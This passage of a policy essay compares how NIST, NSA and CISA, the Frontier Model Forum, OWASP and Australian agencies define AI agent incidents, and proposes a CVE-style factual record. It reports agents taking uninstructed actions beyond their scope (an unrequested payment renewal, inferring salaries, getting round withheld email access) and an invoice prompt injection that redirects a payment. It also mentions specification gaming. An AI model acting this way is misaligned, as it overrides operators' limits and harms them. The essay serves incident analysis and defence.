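Anthropic accepts that each exclusion was reasonable for its own document, but together the exclusions leave out the agent itself as a source of harm. In its own submission, Microsoft raised the same objection to the incident definition. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes agents that are "working as designed" while taking steps a person would probably not approve.

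The gap is somewhat narrower than Anthropic's account suggests. Anthropic quotes the part of NIST's incident definition that requires an act "without lawful authority", but a second part covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. If a company has a written rule against its agents sending messages, the calendar edit breaks that rule and counts as an incident. Few companies are likely to have a written rule against an agent working out salaries from documents it is allowed to read. NIST was also aware of the problem. When it announced the consultation, it listed harm without any adversarial input among the risks it wanted to hear about, such as specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

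In October, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced the term "SI control incident", which covers much of the missing category. SI stands for "super intelligence", the phrase US agencies now use in place of AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies or controls that define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a near-miss.

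Anthropic's examples show how far the new term reaches:

- **The salaries.** By barring the agent from the personnel system, the company implied that salaries were off limits. The case probably counts, if the harm is significant.
- **The calendar invitation.** This counts if someone withheld email access to stop the agent from sending messages. It is less clear if nobody had got round to connecting the mailbox.
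- **The deleted emails.** The user asked for deletions, and the agent misread which ones. It did not get around any control, so the definition fits poorly.

It is therefore still unclear how to classify an honest mistake by an agent with the right permissions. The new definition also does not define "significant", and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. They wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say some practices may apply to companies that deploy such agents.

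The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list a category of risk that fits all three cases, "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", which includes misread instructions. But their guidance doesn't define when such behaviour becomes a reportable incident.

### What common terms would make possible

**Comparable incident reports.** The table uses four sets of terms to describe two payments by the invoice agent. In the first, hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay an attacker. In the second, the agent renews the document-signing subscription without being asked.

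| Source | Payment to the attacker | Unrequested renewal |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Not a control incident in itself, because an attacker directed it | Control incident, if significant |
| Frontier Model Forum, letter to NIST | Rogue action | Rogue action |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Malicious exploitation | Unintended behaviour |
| OWASP | Goal hijack (ASI01) | No obvious match, perhaps tool misuse (ASI02) or a rogue agent (ASI10) |

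A company with eight incidents of the first kind and two of the second could truthfully report either ten rogue actions or two control incidents. An insurer comparing it with a company that had the same incidents but used the other term would see a fivefold difference caused only by terminology.

The word "rogue" causes particular trouble because a manager who reads that an agent "went rogue" can't tell whether to look for an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's letter uses "rogue action" for any unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour, and lists prompt injection as a main cause. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners define a rogue agent as one that an attacker has compromised. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate OWASP's "rogue" category with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, which need no attacker. Yet Auth0, a login services company, summarises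 the same category as compromised agents that deviate from their intended scope.

Test results are comparable only if testers agree on what counts as a successful attack. In the Gray Swan competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate nearly doubled once the count included harmful actions that the agent disclosed to the user. Two testers with the same data could therefore report "attack success rates" that differ by almost a factor of two. Anthropic told NIST that companies in regulated sectors can't make informed decisions about risk without standard ways to measure it.

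**Clear purchasing requirements.** CCC and CRA (2026), two US bodies that represent computing researchers, asked NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into "specific, testable practices" for coding agents. They want guidance that identifies the accountable people, such as a code owner and a security reviewer, and specifies where approval is necessary and how to measure whether oversight is adequate. The company buying the invoice agent could likewise replace "a human in the loop", which is hard to enforce, with a contract clause that the supplier can test. The clause could require the software to hold any payment above $2,000 until a named employee approves the exact amount and payee, and to refuse the payment if nobody answers by the end of the day.

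Anthropic points out that no single company's users are representative. Researchers could combine several companies' data on how often people interrupt agents or refuse requests only if each company defined "interruption" and "refusal" the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also call for shared threat taxonomies across industries.

These benefits are plausible, but none of the groups has measured them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* says that the lack of a shared vocabulary creates confusion, inconsistent governance and gaps in security. The confusion and inconsistent governance follow almost directly from the differences above. The claim about security gaps would need evidence that a company left out a control because of differences in terminology.

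### What NIST heard in its consultation

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* as report AI 800-5 (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that concern about them holds back adoption. They also widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They suggested that government offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

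*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviews the same filings and counts more than 80 substantive comments. The most common position, held by commenters including Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. The most frequently recommended controls were least privilege, isolation or sandboxing, and checks while the agent runs. Several companies wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. Docusign, for example, described an agent that makes a $1 million renewal without a checkpoint.

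Respondents largely agreed on which controls to use, so common names for them look achievable. The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because people can support the same broad term and still disagree about what it requires. Cognition, which makes Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers, but a respondent who considers containers sufficient could also support "isolation". The respondents also chose to take part, and many sell agents or security products, so their agreement reflects the industry's views more than those of the people who use agents.

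Some organizations asked directly for shared records and definitions in their filings. Anthropic and Microsoft wanted a new definition of an incident. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were associated with proposals to extend MITRE's ATLAS and to create a public database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the existing one for ordinary software.

### The case against fixing terms early

Anthropic calls the lack of a settled definition of "AI agent" in some ways "a healthy sign", because developers are still trying many designs with different security needs. It warns that prescriptive rules could lock in a design before anyone knows which works best. Practice can also change quickly. A standard written in early 2026 might have defined oversight as a person approving each action, but by August a classifier was making most of those decisions in new Claude Code sessions.

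Definitions can also favour one architecture. If a standard defined a sandbox as a virtual machine with its own kernel, suppliers that already use virtual machines would comply at once, while makers of lighter sandboxes would have to rebuild their products or lose customers. Wallsten and Oh Lam see the greatest risk in agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own approach as the foundation. Whichever approach NIST chose would become the default. Calling the standard voluntary would do little to prevent this, since courts may use it to judge negligence, and insurers and government buyers may require it.

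Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think one company could currently dictate the terms. The filings came from firms at many layers of the industry, and no layer is concentrated enough for that. They found only one respondent that directly raised the effect on competition. ACT, a trade group for app developers, warned that guidance designed around the largest cloud companies could shut out small developers.

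A new glossary can also add to the confusion it is meant to reduce. The Cloud Security Alliance drew on definitions from standards bodies, consultancies and the main AI companies to produce a single definition of an agent. Its draft adds 14 core capabilities, a five-level maturity scale, six independent axes for classifying agents and a catalogue of 11 agent types. Even with only two values each, the axes would give 64 combinations. The detail may help a specialist who compares many systems, but a company with one invoice agent would have to learn the scheme before using it.

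The change from "AI" to "SI" has added to the confusion. In May, CISA and NSA helped write guidance on "agentic AI", and in October they published advice on "SI agents". The October advice defines these as a generative model with software and tools around it, which is the same kind of system the May guidance covers. People searching for guidance on AI agents may miss the newer document, and those who find both may think SI agents are a more advanced class with separate rules.

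These objections apply mainly to definitions that prescribe a mechanism. Anthropic asks for shared terms for failures while opposing mandated designs, and the two positions are compatible because a definition can state the effect a control must have and leave the method open. For example, "limits enforced from outside the agent" covers both a virtual machine and a lighter sandbox, and a buyer can then ask how strong each one is. "The action cannot proceed until a person agrees" excludes the classifier without implying that a classifier is worse.

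### How CVE spread

In the 1990s, makers of security scanners and databases each had their own names for software flaws. One flaw in phf, a web-server script, had about a dozen names. A customer with two scanners couldn't easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE launched Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each publicly known flaw its own number, such as CVE-1999-0067 for the phf flaw.

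CVE spread partly because companies had to change very little to adopt it. An entry consisted of a number, a short description and some references. Companies could keep their own names, databases and severity ratings, and only had to add the number. Competing suppliers sat on the board that ran the list, and MITRE did not sell a rival scanner. In 2002 NIST gave suppliers another reason to join by recommending that US government agencies favour products that supported CVE. Later, MITRE let many more organisations assign numbers themselves, so the list could grow without one office handling every flaw.

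A shared list also needs someone to maintain it. In April 2025, CISA extended the US government contract that paid for CVE just before it was due to expire.

OWASP's codes for agent risks work similarly, because a company can add "ASI01" to a report without changing its own terms. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that AWS and Microsoft already refer to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats, and Microsoft has organised an account of its product's protections around the new list. But unlike a CVE number, which identifies one flaw, an ASI code identifies a broad type of risk, so two incidents labelled "tool misuse" may have nothing else in common.

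Individual agent failures are harder to catalog than software flaws. Anyone with the affected version of a program can usually check whether it has the flaw. An agent's mistake may depend on the model, the system prompt, the connected tools and what the user meant, and it may not happen again in the next run. Anthropic concedes that no definition can settle in advance whether a given action is a failure, since that often depends on the user's intent and the consequences. It still wants a vocabulary precise enough to compare cases.

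### Record the facts before choosing a label

CVE suggests starting with a small record that fits alongside every group's terms. For agents, that record could state what happened without choosing between "rogue action" and "control incident". If the invoice agent had renewed the subscription and no control had stopped it, the company could write:

```
request:        "process this morning's invoices"
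action:         paid $480 to renew the document-signing service
directed by:    nobody (no outside text mentioned a renewal)
permission:     the agent was allowed to make this payment
limit crossed:  no written rule; nobody had asked for a new contract
controls:       payment limit passed; no approval required
effect:         12-month contract; money left the account
```

Anyone can translate this record into the groups' terms. The payment could be a control incident under the October definition because nobody directed it. The Australian agency and its partners would class it as unintended behaviour, and the Frontier Model Forum would class it as a rogue action. If the third line had instead listed hidden text in an invoice, the October definition would no longer apply, and OWASP would code the incident as ASI01. Unlike the labels, the record also shows which control to fix.

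Two of the lines need judgement. An investigator may not find the text that influenced the agent, so "nobody" should mean that someone searched the whole context and found nothing. The company may disagree with its supplier about whether the request implied a limit. Recording the user's exact words lets an outsider decide that question again later, even if the groups have changed their definitions.
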